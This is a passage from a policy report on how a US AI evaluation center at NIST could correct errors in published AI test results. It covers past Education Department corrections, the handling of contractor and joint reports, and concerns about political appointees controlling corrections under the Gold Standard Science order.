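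It was less careful about publicizing the withdrawal and correction. It announced the withdrawal in an email to reporters and removed the analysis from its website. It released the corrected version on February 14, 2014, the Friday before a holiday weekend, without the education secretary's comment that had accompanied the first version. A researcher who had saved the original November file and missed the news could not have known from the file that it was wrong.

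The PISA error was better documented. In a footnote to a later table of results, NCES stated that a printing error had "compromised" the American reading results for 2006. Anyone who uses the table sees the warning beside the missing score. The Center could do the same whenever it reuses an old score in a new chart, since many readers will never open the original report.

### Why contractor results are harder to correct

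The Education Department was fortunate in both cases. AIR was available to redo its work, and the analysis had cost only $28,300. RTI had a strong reason to cooperate because it held 13 active contracts with the department, worth $196 million. A small AI testing firm whose only order from NIST has expired might have no staff left on the project and nothing to lose by not responding. The Center would then have to pay for a new test, possibly from a different firm, if it could still get the same version of the model.

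AIR's mistake was also easier to fix because the scores for individual schools were public and did not contain the error. If the Center held only a contractor's table of results and learned that the grading program was faulty, it would have to withdraw the number or leave it up with a warning.

A partner's own publication is the hardest to correct, because the Center does not control it. NIST's procedure covers technical reports published "by or for NIST," which would include a report in its series for contractors. NIST could put a withdrawal notice on its own copy, but the contractor might still have the old version on its website. For a benchmark such as DualChem, which Scale AI published itself, the Center could ask Scale to fix an error and could correct any of the Center's own reports that repeated it. The Center could also post a notice that it no longer relied on the result.

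Joint reports have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the Center corrected a score in the Kimi K3 assessment and UK AISI did not, the two governments would be publishing different results from the same test.

### Political control over corrections

Section 7 of the Gold Standard Science order puts a "senior appointee" in charge of handling alleged violations and correcting the information involved. In the Federal Register text, the term means a presidential appointee, someone doing a presidential appointee's job, or a senior executive from outside the career civil service. The senior appointee may consult scientists when setting up the process but does not have to.

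Corrections under section 7 are a response to violations, so they would not cover every mistake. If a tool crashed during a test and nobody could reasonably have noticed, NIST could fix the score in the normal way. But the order requires employees to communicate uncertainty, so a report without margins of error might violate it even if the omission was innocent.

The order also makes this process the "sole and exclusive means" of handling alleged violations of agency policies on using, interpreting and communicating science, unless the law requires otherwise. This provision is better read as leaving the ordinary correction process in place, because the order requires the appointee to follow the Information Quality Act, which required agencies to create that process. An appointee could still argue that the provision covers most disputes about whether an AI report is misleading.

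Scientific societies and some members of Congress object to giving an appointee this role. FABBS's *Executive Order ‘Restoring Gold Standard Science’* (2025), from a federation of behavioral and brain science societies, notes that the order lacks protection against political interference before findings come out. The Office of Rep. Tonko's *Letter to President Trump Re Restoring Gold Standard Science* warns that political staff could "unilaterally" correct scientific work and punish the people who did it. The concern about corrections is fair, but the one about punishment is somewhat overstated, since the appointee can only refer a case to personnel officials, and only if the conduct may also break another agency policy.

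The White House's *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025) presents the order as a way to rebuild trust. The order cites cases in which it says agencies misused science, including pandemic guidance on reopening schools that included edits from a teachers' union. It also cites a fisheries agency's use of a worst-case projection for right whales that the agency believed was "very likely" wrong. A federal appeals court overturned the result. The order also tells agencies to consider dissenting views and protect employees who hold them.

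These examples and NIST's handling of Bernstein's complaint, in which its scientists defended a doubtful label without testing it, support the claim that agencies sometimes need outside correction. But the school guidance shows outside influence on scientific advice, so it is an odd argument for giving politicians more control. And a court corrected the whale decision, after hearing both sides, and published its reasons.

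In the order's first year, critics gained more evidence that agencies have used it to justify removing or undermining sound science. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, describe how NOAA, another Commerce agency, shut down climate.gov in June 2025. NOAA told visitors in a banner that it had redirected them to comply with the order, but the administration did not explain which part the site had violated. Gehrke and Pacenza also describe a federal health page on vaccines and autism that now calls the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim," although decades of research support it. None of these examples involves an AI test, and they do not show that a section 7 proceeding led to the changes.

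The Center's findings are open to similar pressure, because they affect companies that the government wants to help or to keep out of the American market. The order also directs agencies to review their scientific evaluations from January 2021 to January 2025 and bring them into line with the order. That period includes the Center's evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its first joint evaluation with the UK.

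The Commerce Department's 2025 plan for carrying out the order could also discourage honest corrections. The plan puts the Deputy Secretary in charge of that work and lists example measures of scientific quality, one of which treats "lower rates of retracted or corrected findings" as a sign of success. An office can lower that rate by making fewer mistakes or by refusing to admit them.

The White House tells agencies to report uncertainty and the limits of their findings, but its guidance sets no procedure for changing a finding after publication. NIST could reduce the risk of political misuse by applying its technical report procedure to the Center's web pages. An appointee could still order a withdrawal, but NIST would have to publish the reason and would normally keep the original online, so outside scientists could judge whether the finding was wrong.
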